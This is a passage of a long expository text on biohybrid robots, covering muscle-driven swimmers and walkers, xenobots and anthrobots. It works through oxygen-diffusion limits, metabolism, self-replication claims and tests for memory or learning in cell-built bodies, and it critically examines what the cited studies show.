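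In 2012 a team from the California Institute of Technology and Harvard used the same principle to build a swimmer modelled on a young jellyfish, which they called a medusoid. They seeded rat heart cells on a silicone film about 20 micrometres thick. Their first design copied the round body and muscle layout of an older jellyfish and did not swim. Jellyfish tissue has soft folds that let it close into a bell, but a flat silicone disc can't close without buckling. The team then cut the film into eight lobes that could each bend freely. Electrodes on either side of the bath delivered one pulse a second, and the lobes snapped inwards together, then recoiled more slowly. Most medusoids travelled between 0.4 and 0.7 body lengths per stroke, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for young jellyfish.

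The medusoid matched the jellyfish only in how it swam. Its contractions weakened after up to an hour of testing, probably because the electric field and handling had damaged it. The jellyfish pushes water into its bell to catch food. The medusoid produced a similar current, but it had no mouth, and its cells absorbed glucose directly from the bath.

The ray, built four years later, was 16.3 millimetres long, weighed about 10 milligrams and carried some 200,000 heart cells. Its muscle could only pull the fins down. Instead of a second layer of muscle to lift them, it had a thin gold skeleton that stored part of the energy of each downstroke and raised the fins again. A light pulse at the front of a fin started a wave of contraction that ran back along the winding track of cells, so the fin rippled as a real ray's does. In three rays that the team tested both ways, the rippling stroke averaged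 1.85 millimetres a second, compared with 1.03 when the whole fin contracted at once.

The team steered the ray by pulsing light at its two fins at different rates. A fin swam best at 1.5 to 2 pulses a second and worst at 1 or 3, so pulsing one side at 1.5 and the other at 3 made the ray turn. It completed an obstacle course of about 250 millimetres this way. A person switched between the pulse patterns with two push buttons. Nothing in the ray compared the light on its left with the light on its right or chose a direction, so it did not follow the light as a moth does, although the word "phototactic" in the paper's title suggests that it did.

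The ray kept at least 80 per cent of its initial speed for up to six days, but it swam for only 15 minutes a day. After each swim in the salt solution, it went back into an incubator with a richer fluid. At 1.5 strokes a second, that makes 1,350 timed strokes a day and about 8,100 in six days.

Parker's group later built a much more advanced robot, a fish driven by human heart cells, described in Lee (2022), *An autonomously swimming biohybrid fish designed with human cardiac biophysics*. The cells came frozen from a company that grows them from stem cells. The team built the body from paper tape and gelatin, added a plastic fin as a float, and covered both sides with muscle. When one side contracts, it bends the body and stretches the other side. The stretch makes that side contract, which stretches the first side again. Opposed muscles drive the wingbeats of many insects in a similar way.

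The fish also has a simple pacemaker, a small island of heart cells partly insulated from the main sheet. A cell that begins to fire loses current to its resting neighbours. Cells in a small island have fewer neighbours than cells in the middle of a large sheet, so they reach their firing point sooner. Lee reports that 72 per cent of activations began in the island, and 91 per cent did when the team also rounded off the corners of the main sheet. Cultured heart cells apparently lack the ion channels that set the pace in an adult heart, and their rhythm comes instead from repeated calcium releases inside the cells.

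The fish beat its tail 38 million times in 108 days, an average of about four beats a second, according to Cosmos' *Fish built with plastic and heart cells swims for three months*. It never found its own food. Every four days someone replaced its culture fluid with 12 millilitres of fresh fluid, for a total of about a third of a litre.

Burrows (2022), in *Biohybrid fish made from human cardiac cells swims like the heart beats*, quotes Parker on the challenge of matching the human heart, which beats over a billion times in a lifetime while "simultaneously rebuilding its cells on the fly." The fish managed less than 4 per cent of that many beats. Its cells must have replaced many of their proteins in that time, or they could hardly have kept contracting, but the fish could not replace muscle cells that died.

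### Legs and fingers with skeletal muscle

Shoji Takeuchi's laboratory at the University of Tokyo has built larger machines from skeletal muscle. Its two-legged walker of 2024 had a strip of cultured muscle along each flexible leg and stood in a tank of fluid, held upright by a float and weighted feet. The researchers held electrodes near one leg and then the other, and each pulse bent a leg and moved it forward. The walker covered 5.4 millimetres a minute, less than a quarter of the speed of the early film swimmer. To turn it, they stimulated one leg every five seconds while the other anchored it, and a quarter turn took about a minute.

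The laboratory's hand, described in 2025, is about 18 centimetres long and has fingers with several joints. A single strip of cultured muscle is too weak to bend such a finger, so the team grew many thin strips of human muscle and rolled them into bundles that pull on the fingers through cables. A bundle can pull with about 8 millinewtons, roughly the weight of a 0.8-gram object, and shorten by about 4 millimetres. This was enough for the hand to make a scissors gesture and pick up a plastic pipette tip. The muscle weakened after ten minutes of stimulation but recovered after an hour's rest.

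People find this recovery lifelike. A tired muscle can rebuild its energy reserves and restore the balance of ions across its membranes, whereas a worn electric motor does not improve with rest. But recovery from fatigue alone doesn't show that the muscle has replaced any of its structure. A rechargeable battery also gives less after heavy use and recovers somewhat with rest, and nobody takes this as a sign that the battery repairs itself. The months of beating in the fish are better evidence that muscle replaces its structure.

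Like the ray, the walker and the hand run on open-loop control, in which the controller sends a pulse without measuring how the muscle responds. Miriam Filippi, who leads a team working on biohybrid robots at ETH Zurich, told Orange that her group wants to embed sensors in artificial muscle "to give them an awareness of their level of contraction." The machine could then adjust each pulse to the previous contraction. "Awareness" here means only that the machine would measure contraction as a thermostat measures temperature.

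### Nerve cells as the trigger

Hyegi Min, Rashid Bashir and colleagues at the University of Illinois have replaced the outside pulse with living nerve cells, according to *Grainger Engineers Advance Field of Biohybrid Robotics* (Libman, 2025), a news article from the university's engineering college. They printed a two-legged skeleton and filled it with mouse muscle cells, which grew into contracting strips. They then added neurons genetically modified to respond to blue light. The neurons formed junctions with the muscle, like those nerves form in the body. Tiny wireless lights on top of the robot made the neurons fire, which made the muscle contract. The crawler moved faster with slow pulses of light than with rapid ones, which produced weaker movements.

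The article goes too far in presenting these as the first biohybrid robots in which neurons drive the muscle. Taher Saif's group at the same university had reported a swimmer driven by light-sensitive motor neurons in 2019, and Mestre and colleagues, who include Saif, had mentioned devices that culture nerve and muscle together.

The crawlers kept moving after the light went off. Libman takes this to show that the neurons "were learning and adapting as they do in animals." Min says the system can operate on its own "once neurons are trained or modulated to a specific mode."

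Learning usually means a lasting change, caused by experience, in how a system responds. Movement that continues after a stimulus may result from such a change, but it can also come from activity that has not yet died down. Neurons in a dish connect to one another as well as to muscle. If enough of them excite each other in a loop, a burst of firing can continue without further input, much as some seizures outlast the electrical stimulus that set them off. The muscle may also be twitching on its own, as young skeletal muscle does in culture.

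Two experiments would separate these possibilities. The team could block the junctions with a drug such as curare. If the movement continued, the neurons would not be causing it. They could also train one group of crawlers with slow pulses and another with fast ones, let both groups fall quiet, and give them the same test pulse a day later. If the two groups responded differently, and untrained crawlers of the same age responded differently from both, the neurons or the muscle would have retained something from the training. The news article reports no such comparison.

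Ashby's homeostat did better by this standard, since it kept the response that his punishments had taught it. The crawlers received nothing comparable to punishment or reward, because their movements did not affect whether the light came on. Even if the crawlers do learn, that would not distinguish them from the homeostat, which few people suspect of feeling anything.

The nerve cells also seem to keep the muscle alive for longer. The group's earlier crawlers, which had only muscle, lasted about 10 days, while the new ones worked for over two weeks and their muscle remained active for another week. Min's explanation is that neurons release substances that muscle needs to develop, and muscle releases substances that can make neurons fire more. Libman acknowledges that nobody has verified this mechanism. If it is correct, the robot itself produces some of what keeps its muscle going, instead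 of getting it all from the fluid, which would be a small step towards closure. Both tissues would still get their glucose and oxygen from outside.

### Why the muscles stay small

Filippi told Orange that biohybrid muscles had not grown beyond about a centimetre, because their cells must stay in contact with nutrients, and that most produce only micronewtons or a few millinewtons of force. The muscles of the Tokyo hand are longer than a centimetre, but they are bundles of thin strips. The hard limit is on thickness, usually because of the oxygen supply.

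Take a flat slab of muscle with thickness T and fluid on both sides. Let C be the oxygen concentration at its surfaces, D the rate at which oxygen diffuses through the tissue, and Q the amount of oxygen that each unit of volume consumes per second. Let c(x) be the concentration at a distance x from the middle of the slab. In a steady state, diffusion must replace what the cells consume at every depth:

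D·c″(x) = Q

If the concentration at both surfaces is C, the solution is

c(x) = C − (Q/2D)·(T²/4 − x²)

Oxygen is scarcest in the middle, where x is zero and the concentration is C − QT²/8D. The slab is as thick as it can be when this falls to zero, which gives

T = √(8DC/Q)

Typical values for D and C at body temperature are 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second and 0.2 moles per cubic metre, the latter for fluid in contact with ordinary air. The heart of a person at rest uses about 8 millilitres of oxygen per 100 grams of muscle each minute, or about 0.06 moles per cubic metre per second. Putting these into the formula gives

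T = √(8 × 2 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.2 / 0.06) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ metres

or about a quarter of a millimetre. Resting skeletal muscle uses perhaps a twentieth as much oxygen, and its limit is √20, or about 4.5, times greater, which comes to roughly a millimetre. It uses far more when it works, so a strip that survives at rest can suffocate in the middle during exercise. Cultured muscle is usually less dense and weaker than muscle in the body, and may be able to grow somewhat thicker than these figures suggest. If oxygen can reach only one surface, the limit is half as great.

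Because T grows with the square root of C, even a large increase in C raises the limit only modestly. Bubbling pure oxygen through the fluid instead of air raises C about fivefold but T only 2.2-fold. To supply a slab of beating heart muscle one centimetre thick, C would have to be almost 1,900 times its level in fluid exposed to air.

In animals, blood vessels bring oxygen to within a few hundredths of a millimetre of nearly every muscle cell. Most biohybrid robots have no vessels, so their builders have to keep the muscle thin. Lee seeded 220,000 cells on each square centimetre of the fish, which makes a layer on the order of ten micrometres thick, far below the limit set by oxygen supply. The Tokyo hand instead uses rolled bundles of thin strips. A muscle's force grows with its cross-section, so many thin strips can together pull as hard as one thick strip, whose inner cells would suffocate.

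### An inventory of the ray

A complete recipe for the ray has been published, which makes it possible to estimate how much of it is muscle. If a young rat's heart cell weighs about two nanograms, the muscle weighs about 0.4 milligrams, or 4 per cent of the whole robot. *Principles for the design of multicellular engineered living systems* describes hybrid systems as ranging from 90 per cent biological material to 90 per cent non-biological, and by weight the ray falls beyond the non-biological end.

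| Part | Does it metabolize? | What it needs to last | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart muscle | Yes | Warmth, oxygen, glucose, amino acids and serum | Its own proteins and small tears in cell membranes |
| Fibronectin lines | No | A surface to hold them | Nothing, though the cells may add protein of their own |
| Silicone body and gold skeleton | No | Nothing for as long as the experiment runs | Nothing |
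| Lights, optical fibres and control computer | No | Mains electricity | Nothing |

Two fluids kept the muscle alive. The ray swam in a solution that contained salts, glucose and a chemical to keep its acidity steady. This supplied fuel but no amino acids, the building blocks of protein. The ray spent more than 23 hours a day in an incubator, in a fluid containing amino acids, vitamins and 2 per cent serum from the blood of unborn calves. Myosin in a living rat's heart has a half-life of around five days. If it broke down at the same rate in the ray, more than half of the myosin present at the start of the six-day test was gone by the end. The ray could hardly have kept four-fifths of its speed unless its cells were making more.

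So the muscle takes in matter and rebuilds itself, as the turnover condition requires, but only under conditions that people maintain. Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues (2022), in *Biological Robots*, contrast frog embryo cells, which survive in fresh water without food, with mammalian cells, which need a special fluid with nutrients, growth factors and a carefully adjusted level of carbon dioxide. The ray's muscle also has no immune system, so the laboratory must keep out bacteria, which would grow well in the fluid.

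The ray can repair damage only within individual cells. Heart muscle cells rarely divide after the first days of life, and the ray has no stem cells to replace them. A cut through the muscle on one fin would therefore probably leave a permanent gap, which might stop the wave of contraction from reaching the back of the fin. *Principles for the design of multicellular engineered living systems* treats repair after injury as something builders would have to add, using stem cells and immune cells.

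If the feeding stopped, the muscle would fail fairly soon. A working heart cell holds enough ATP for well under a minute of beating and must keep making more. Without glucose in the fluid, the cells would use up their small reserves of sugar and fat, then begin to break down their own proteins. The strokes would weaken, but the controls would receive no signal about the shortage, so the person pressing the buttons would have to notice the ray slowing down. As ATP ran out, the pumps would stop clearing calcium from the cells. Myosin also needs ATP to let go of the filaments it has pulled, so the muscle would stiffen, as a body does after death. Eventually the cell membranes would burst.

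After that, fresh glucose would not revive the muscle. The silicone and gold would still be intact, and the team could probably clean them, print new lines of fibronectin and seed the same body with cells from another litter of rats.

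## How frog and human cells become moving bodies

Every part of a xenobot is living tissue, with no silicone fin or gold skeleton. Its builders usually start with the animal cap, a patch of cells from the upper end of an early frog embryo. In a growing embryo, these cells form skin and nervous tissue. If a researcher cuts the patch out and leaves it in mildly salty water, it closes into a ball and forms only skin. Xenobot builders reshape this ball, add other tissue to it, or leave it unaltered and use the way it moves.

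### Evolution in a simulator, carving by hand

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, used an evolutionary algorithm to find shapes for the first xenobots. The program assembled virtual bodies from small blocks, some passive like skin and some that swelled and shrank like heart muscle. It began with a random population, ran each body through ten seconds of simulated physics with the muscle beating twice a second, and scored it by how far it travelled. It deleted the slow bodies and replaced them with randomly altered copies of the fast ones. The team ran the search 100 times, each from a new random population, and kept the best body from each search.

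The early winning designs were unsuitable for building real xenobots. They bounded across dry virtual ground and touched it for only 52.7 per cent of the test on average, whereas a real xenobot is slightly heavier than water and always keeps some of its underside on the dish. Kriegman and colleagues therefore added buoyancy and drag to the simulation, and gave each muscle block a random timing so that no body could depend on perfect coordination. The new designs touched the ground for 93.3 per cent of the test.

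The team then discarded most of these designs. They scrambled the muscle timing again and favoured the bodies that kept moving fastest, because a shape that works with only one exact rhythm would probably fail in living tissue. They also removed shapes that nobody could carve. Embryonic tissue pulls small gaps shut, and only notches at least 100 micrometres wide, about 12 per cent of the body's length, stayed open. They rejected any body that was more than half muscle, both to leave room for other tissues in future designs and because muscle uses much more energy than skin.

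Douglas Blackiston built the chosen bodies by hand. The team injected young embryos with a genetic message that stops skin cells from growing cilia, tiny beating hairs that can also move the body, so that only muscle could drive it. Blackiston cut heart-forming tissue from an older embryo and placed it between two animal caps. The layers healed together in an hour, and he carved the result with fine forceps and an electrically heated wire 13 micrometres thick. Sam Kriegman told EMBS, an international society for biomedical engineering, that the finished bodies moved by "pushing off the floor of the petri dish."

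To test the simulation's predictions, the team made six copies of one design and filmed them in 27 ten-minute runs. The copies moved in the predicted direction more consistently than chance would explain. When the team turned the bodies upside down, both the virtual and the living versions travelled much less far. This is good evidence that the body's shape and the placement of its muscle produced the movement, since beating tissue that drifted at random would travel about as far either way up. But the test covered only one design, and predicting its direction is easier than predicting how fast a new design will go.

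The living bodies did better than the model in one respect. The simulation treated the timing of the heart cells as noise, but the real cells beat in step, as they do in a heart, and this helped the bodies move. The team built other designs only in part. For example, the search had produced a body with a central pouch that could carry an object. The team carved a body with such a hole but added no muscle, so only the virtual version carried anything.

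### Skin that swims

A ball of skin can also move without muscle or carving. In *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines*, Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues (2021) let the frog cells form the body themselves and left the cilia in place. Loose cells from an animal cap stick together when they touch. Over about five days they become the ordinary cell types of tadpole skin, including mucus-secreting cells, salt-pumping cells and cells with dozens of cilia each. The cilia beat in waves that drive fluid along the skin of an embryo, and on a free ball the same waves push the ball through the water, usually along a corkscrew path. Blackiston and colleagues note in *Biological Robots* that early tadpoles glide in the same way and at the same speed.

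The carved xenobots of 2020 also closed their own wounds, which the swimming ray with its rat heart cells could hardly have done. Embryonic skin cells cling to one another and spread over gaps. This is enough to explain the healing, so nothing in the body has to register the injury. Kriegman compares the body to a bundle of sticky particles that adhere blindly.

Xenobots also gather particles into piles as a side effect of swimming, though the result looks like tidying. When researchers scatter small particles in a dish with a group of xenobots, each body pushes whatever lies in its path, and a day later the particles have collected in piles where many pushes left them. Xenobots sometimes collide, stick together and circle each other for several turns before they separate. The 2020 simulation, which contained only blocks and simulated physics, also produced this circling.

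### Making new xenobots from loose cells

When the particles in the dish are living cells, the piles can develop into new xenobots. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, put 12 swimming balls of about 3,000 cells each into a 60-millimetre dish with about 60,000 loose cells from frog embryos. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles, where the cells stuck together. Piles of at least 50 cells grew cilia over five days and began to swim. The team then moved the new balls to another dish of loose cells, where they could make piles of their own. Without any swimming balls in the dish, the loose cells never formed new ones.

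In four of five trials the process stopped after the balls had produced one generation, and in the fifth after two. The offspring in each generation were smaller and fewer than those before, until the piles were too small to develop into swimmers. Tripling the density of loose cells from 50 to 150 per square millimetre did not make the offspring noticeably larger.

Changing the parents' shape did help. The team ran another evolutionary search, scored this time by the number of generations, and the best shape they could build was a C, whose open mouth caught loose cells and carried them along. In three trials, C-shaped parents produced two, three and four generations, and the team ended the shortest trial early because fungus had got into the dish. The average rose from 1.2 generations to 3. (Kriegman and colleagues call this an increase of 250 per cent, but it is one of 150 per cent.)

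However, the offspring of the C-shaped parents were balls, so they did not inherit the shape that made their parents good at collecting cells. The C shape helped only by making the first generation larger. Across all eight trials, the size of the first offspring strongly predicted how many generations would follow.

"Self-replication" is therefore a generous description. A bacterium makes the material for two bacteria out of its food before it divides, but a xenobot makes none of the material in its offspring. The cells come from other frog embryos with their own energy supply, and the xenobot only pushes them together. Blackiston calls the process fragile, and people have to keep the temperature within a range that suits frog embryos, choose the number of swimmers and the density of the cells, change the fluid regularly to prevent contamination, and supply new cells every week.

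Joshua Bongard, the computer scientist on the team, is more impressed by how few instructions the xenobots need. The mathematician John von Neumann had imagined a self-copying machine that follows a stored description of itself. A xenobot has no stored description of how to collect cells. Its shape determines how it moves, and its movement determines whether the cells end up in piles. This is a real difference, but it is irrelevant to a metabolic view, which depends on whether a body keeps producing itself, not on whether it makes copies. A mule, for example, rebuilds its own tissue every day even though it can't reproduce.

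### Swimmers from an adult windpipe

Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) showed in *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* that cells from the airways of adult human donors can also form moving bodies, so the ability is not limited to cells from frog embryos, which are unusually adaptable. In the body, the airway cells line the windpipe and its branches, where their cilia sweep mucus towards the throat.

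The team embedded single airway cells in a soft gel. Over two weeks, each cell divided and formed a hollow ball with its cilia on the inside, as in a windpipe. Such a ball can't swim, because its cilia stir only the fluid in its cavity. The team then dissolved the gel and moved the balls into a watery medium in dishes they could not stick to. Within about a week, the layers of cells had rearranged themselves so that the cilia faced outwards, and many of the balls began to move. The balls moved much less when the team added a drug that stops cilia from beating.

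The finished anthrobots measured from 30 to 500 micrometres across and swam at 5 to 50 micrometres a second. About half of the 2,281 balls that the team followed never moved in three weeks, although most of them had cilia. The team filmed about 200 of the others for five hours each, divided the recordings into half-minute periods and sorted these by how straight or circular the path was. If a pattern has a chance p of continuing into the next half-minute, it lasts on average

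30 / (1 − p) seconds

provided that p does not depend on how long the pattern has already gone on. The averages in the last column follow from this formula.

| Path | Share of all periods | Chance of continuing | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 32% | 92.1% | 6.3 minutes |
| Straight | 36% | 80.0% | 2.5 minutes |
| Curved | 19% | 75.3% | 2 minutes |
| Irregular | 13% | 39.6% | 50 seconds |

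Anthrobots almost never switched directly between circling and swimming straight. How each one moved depended mostly on the shape and cilia it had grown. Those that stayed put were mostly small and round, with cilia spread evenly over them, so that their pushes cancelled out. Those that swam straight were usually larger and less regular, with cilia all over. Those that circled tended to have their cilia bunched on one part of the surface, so the push was lopsided.

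In the best-known experiment with anthrobots, Gumuskaya and colleagues grew a flat layer of human nerve cells and scratched a gap through it. Single anthrobots could travel along the gap. To test repair, the team let several anthrobots fuse into a larger clump and placed it by hand across the gap. In five of ten attempts the clump stayed in contact with both sides for three days, and in all five the nerve cells grew back underneath it. The new growth was about as dense as the undamaged layer, while the gap on either side of the clump stayed mostly empty.

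A piece of agarose, a seaweed jelly, had no such effect when the team laid it on a scratch for four days, so pressure from above is not enough. Something about the living clump must matter, perhaps a substance that its cells release, but Gumuskaya and colleagues do not know what. They also do not know whether other living cells would have worked as well. A clump of ordinary, motionless airway cells would be the obvious comparison, since swimming seems to have played no part once the bridge was in place. The nerve cells grew in a dish, next to human tissue that promoted their growth, so it would be misleading to describe the result as robots that heal nerves.

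### Living on yolk

Frog eggs contain yolk, a store of protein and fat, and every cell of the early embryo inherits some. A young tadpole lives on the yolk for its first days, until its mouth opens and it starts to eat. A xenobot also lives on yolk, but never grows a mouth. The self-forming xenobots of 2021 lasted about nine to ten days in plain salt water, and Kriegman and colleagues give 10 to 14 days for those in their replication experiments. Then the body sheds cells and falls apart. With nutrients in the fluid, xenobots have lived for months.

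A larger body does not, in principle, last longer. If each cell holds an amount of energy e and uses it at a rate m, a body of N cells has a store of Ne, uses Nm, and lasts

Ne / Nm = e / m

which does not depend on N. An offspring of 50 cells should therefore starve no sooner than its 3,000-cell parent, as long as their cells are alike and equally active. Adding muscle raises the average m and shortens the life of the whole body, if the tissues share their stores. This is why the 2020 team limited it.

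Oxygen has to come from outside in either case. The limit that keeps cultured muscle thin also applies to a ball, though the geometry is kinder. With Q (oxygen use), D (diffusion) and C (concentration at the surface) as before, the oxygen that crosses a shell at distance r from the centre must match what the cells inside the shell use, so

4πr²·D·c′(r) = (4/3)πr³·Q

which gives c′(r) = Qr/3D. Between the centre and the surface at radius R, the concentration therefore rises by QR²/6D. The centre runs out of oxygen when this equals C, that is, when

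Q = 6DC/R²

For a xenobot 0.6 millimetres across, with the values of D and C used for muscle, this comes to about 0.027 moles per cubic metre per second. Resting heart muscle uses oxygen at more than twice that rate, so a solid ball of it this size would run out of oxygen in the middle. Resting skeletal muscle uses about a ninth of 0.027. Skin cells in cool water probably use oxygen at a rate closer to skeletal muscle's, in which case a xenobot can get all its oxygen through its surface.

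Anthrobots have no yolk because adult cells carry none, and they depend on a nutrient medium that a technician replaces every three days. Gumuskaya and colleagues give their lifespan as 45 to 60 days in one passage and four to six weeks in another. At the end of their lives, Anthrobots break down into debris.

None of these bodies feeds, digests or excretes as an animal does. Xenobots push particles into piles but do not eat them. In a nutrient medium, each cell absorbs dissolved sugar and amino acids, as the ray's muscle did. Carbon dioxide and other wastes seep out through the cells into the fluid, and someone removes them by changing it. The mucus that some skin cells release has a function on a tadpole, but it does not clear waste from a gut, because these bodies have no gut. Kriegman and colleagues suggested in 2020 that future xenobots could find and digest toxic waste, but their cells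 would first need additional enzymes and sensors.

A xenobot in salt water has a metabolism. Its cells burn yolk and can use the yolk's amino acids to replace worn-out proteins. The solution contains salts and a little antibiotic but no food, so nearly all the material for this rebuilding came from the mother frog, and the xenobot has no way to find more.

### Gene activity outside the embryo

Xenobot cells have ordinary frog DNA, but they may use it differently once they are free of the embryo. Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells*, measured gene activity with RNA sequencing, which counts the working copies, or transcripts, that cells make of their genes. They compared week-old swimming balls of cells with frog embryos of the same age, using three samples of each. Each sample pooled 50 xenobots or ten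 embryos.

Of about 28,000 transcripts, 1,962 were much more abundant in the xenobots and 5,053 were much less abundant. The team did not interpret the decreases, since a ball of skin lacks the transcripts of muscle and gut. The increases are also hard to interpret, because skin is only about a tenth of an embryo, so any gene active in skin will look far more active in a body that is all skin. Pai and colleagues therefore removed every gene known to be active in the main cell types of frog skin, discarded duplicates and genes they could not identify, and matched the rest to human genes, which left 537 genes.

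These included genes for cilia and motor proteins, tissue building, metabolism, stress responses, and sensing sound and touch. The list had none of the important genes for making gut or muscle, or for laying out a front and back. The xenobots were apparently not starting to grow the missing parts of a frog, and nothing suggests that they would acquire a gut if they lived longer.

It is unclear how far the 537 genes reflect a new way of life. The catalogue of skin genes used for the subtraction came from much younger embryos, because nobody had one for the right age. A gene that normal skin switches on between those ages would therefore have remained among the 537. Cilia genes also remained, which surprised Pai and colleagues, but one would expect this if the subtraction was incomplete. Comparing xenobots with skin from embryos of the same age would settle much of this uncertainty.

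The activity of 96 per cent of the genes also varied more between xenobot samples than between embryo samples. Pai and colleagues suggest that cells in an unfamiliar situation try different patterns of gene activity until one works. But each sample pooled 50 xenobots, so the measurement compares batches rather than individuals. Small differences in how people cut and kept each batch could also produce the extra variation.

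Because of the hearing genes, the team tested whether xenobots respond to vibration. They filmed seven xenobots for ten minutes, vibrated the dish at 300 hertz for ten minutes, and filmed them for ten more. During the vibration the xenobots stopped spinning in place and swam faster and straighter, and afterwards they went back to spinning. Day-old xenobots without cilia didn't move, so the vibration was not simply shaking them about. Embryos of the same age, which also glide on cilia, did not move differently during the vibration. However, the team had given the embryos an anaesthetic to stop them from using their muscles. Because the anaesthetic blocks responses to stimuli, it may have blocked a response to the vibration, so the comparison does not show that the response is new to xenobots.

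### An old explant or a new machine

Embryologists have studied animal caps for decades and knew well before 2020 that ciliated pieces of embryo can swim. When the xenobot papers appeared, several developmental biologists objected, often on social media, that the team had renamed a familiar explant and called it a robot. A similar objection could be made to anthrobots, because Gumuskaya and colleagues themselves describe three other recent methods for growing airway balls with cilia on the outside. The teams behind those methods call the results organoids and use them to study the lung.

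The makers of xenobots do not answer with one voice. In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston and colleagues each wrote a separate reply, and Blackiston concedes the most. He agrees that the simplest xenobots are animal caps and that people should call them so, and he avoids the word "xenobot". He has no claim to have discovered that they swim, and he says that their cilia and muscles behave predictably, "like windup toys". The new part, in his view, is the engineering: a builder can place muscle at chosen points, carve a shape and predict what it will do. He would reserve the word "biomachine" for bodies whose movement somebody has designed or put to use. (He does not regard any of them as organisms either.)

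Engineers usually program a living cell by adding genes to it. Michael Levin argues that they can also program cells by removing the signals that normally hold them in place. He also argues that skin cells freed in this way do things that neither their genes nor their history in the frog would have predicted. He invites biologists to register their predictions of what other cells will do before anyone runs the experiments.

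Levin is right that nobody had predicted that balls of frog skin would assemble more balls. Swimming is a weaker example, because embryologists had already seen it. "Programming" ordinarily means that the programmer can choose among many outcomes, but someone who cuts out an animal cap gets a swimming ball whether or not they want one. The best evidence of control comes from the cases Blackiston relies on, the muscle-driven design that moved in the predicted direction and the C shape that added generations. Those choices determined direction or the number of offspring, and people made them before the body started to move.

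Kriegman writes in his reply that xenobots "cannot solve any problems at all" yet. He takes them to run on open-loop control, like the ray, because a bundle of motors with no senses can also seem to change its mind suddenly or take an interest in an object when something tips it into a new position. The 2025 vibration experiment may be an exception. To confirm this, researchers would have to find out whether the vibration directly changes how each cilium beats, or whether the cells detect it and signal to one another.

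## Memory and nervous systems in cell-built organisms

The vibrating dish changed how xenobots swam, but only while it vibrated. Pain usually has longer effects. A dog that cuts its paw limps for days and may avoid the place where it happened for years. One possible sign of affect in a xenobot would therefore be a change in behavior that outlasts the experience that caused it.

### A protein that turns red

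The earliest claim about memory in xenobots concerns the self-forming ones of 2021. Their makers injected frog embryos with messenger RNA for a protein that glows green until violet light (about 390 nanometres) permanently turns it red. The University of Vermont's *Scientists Create Next Generation Living Robots* describes a test in which ten xenobots made from these embryos swam for two hours over a surface with one lit spot. At the end, three glowed red, presumably because they had crossed the spot.

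The colour of the red xenobots recorded where they had been, but only the experimenters could use that record. Nothing in the cells is known to respond to the protein's colour, so there is no reason to expect red xenobots to swim differently from green ones. The protein works much like the badges worn by hospital staff who work with X-rays, which darken with radiation but do not learn from it. Even a computer's memory does more, because a stored bit can change what the program does next.

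An engineer could connect the record to behaviour, for example by having the light activate a gene that slows the cilia. The xenobot would then move differently after crossing the lit spot, which would satisfy a minimal definition of learning. But the engineer would have decided that the light should matter, and the xenobot would have no more at stake in it than the homeostat has in its 45-degree limit.

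### Traces left by chemicals

Later experiments looked for effects that nobody had built in. A bioRxiv preprint from March 2026, which had not been peer reviewed, described xenobots made only of frog skin, with no carving and no neurons. According to its abstract, which Cowing (2026) republished as *Behavioral, Physiological, and Transcriptional Mechanisms of Memory in a Synthetic Living Construct*, the experimenters briefly exposed the xenobots to either an extract of frog embryo cells or ATP.

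ATP carries energy inside cells, but ATP outside a cell often means that a nearby cell has burst, and many tissues respond to it as they do to injury. An extract of broken cells may contain ATP along with other signals. ATP and this kind of extract are therefore the closest things to a harmful stimulus that anyone has tried in a memory experiment on xenobots.

Both chemicals changed the xenobots' paths. The team also mapped the speed and direction of the fluid around each body, and found that the regions of strongest thrust had changed even though the cilia kept beating as before. Perhaps the cells released a different amount of mucus, or the cilia changed the direction of their stroke. Either could redirect the flow. The images of these changes are based on four xenobots for the extract and five for ATP.

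The preprint's larger claim is that the two exposures left "distinct, long-term, stimulus-specific memories", which the team detected in gene activity and in the cells' physiology. The exposures also changed the pattern of calcium signals across the body. The abstract doesn't include how long the memories lasted or what controls were used. Xenobots live for about ten days, so "long-term" could mean an hour or most of a lifetime. The proper comparison is with xenobots handled the same way in plain fluid, because moving a xenobot between dishes might leave a trace.

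A difference between the two traces would be more informative than a general stress response, but lasting, specific traces are common in living tissue. Skin exposed to strong sunlight darkens over several days, stays dark for weeks, and burns less easily the next time. Daily work with a spade causes calluses where the handle rubs. Both could be called memories, but we could not infer anything about feeling from memory in that sense.

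A stronger case for learning without neurons comes from *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism. It contracts when jolted, but after many harmless jolts it mostly stops reacting, which psychologists call habituation. If the cell is left alone, the reaction returns, but a second series of jolts suppresses it faster than the first did, so the cell has kept something from its earlier experience. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) reports that Wallace Marshall's team traced the effect to proteins the cell already has. Each jolt lets in calcium, which activates an enzyme called CaMKII. The enzyme attaches chemical tags to certain proteins, and the cell becomes less likely to contract with each jolt. Nerve cells also use CaMKII when they strengthen their connections.

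Memory may require very little machinery. Harvard Medical School's *How Cells Habituate* describes computer models in which four networks of molecules showed hallmarks of habituation seen in animals. The cognitive scientist Sam Gershman told Quanta Magazine, in *What Can a Cell Remember* (2025), that memory is useful to all living systems, including those that existed long before brains. If he is right, evidence of memory in a xenobot would only confirm what is already known, that it is made of living cells.

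In his interview with Craig (*Michael Levin*), Michael Levin calls the idea that memory and learning occur only in brains "just an assumption", and he treats behavioural tests as the way to find out where else they occur. This is a good reason to run the tests, but passing them doesn't show that something has affect, since a habituating *Stentor* may simply have more tags on its proteins.

### How to test for learning

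Abramson and Levin (2021), in *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, proposed that researchers study synthetic organisms with the methods psychologists use on animals. Researchers can use these methods without assuming anything about what the subject is made of, but they need careful controls because many changes in behaviour only look like learning.

Habituation is the easiest form of memory to test. Every few minutes, an experimenter could repeat the vibration that Pai and colleagues used and see whether the response shrinks. A shrinking response might only mean that the cilia are tired, so the experimenter should then switch to a different frequency that normally produces an equally strong response. A tired xenobot would respond weakly to the new frequency too, but a habituated one would respond to it more strongly than to the old one.

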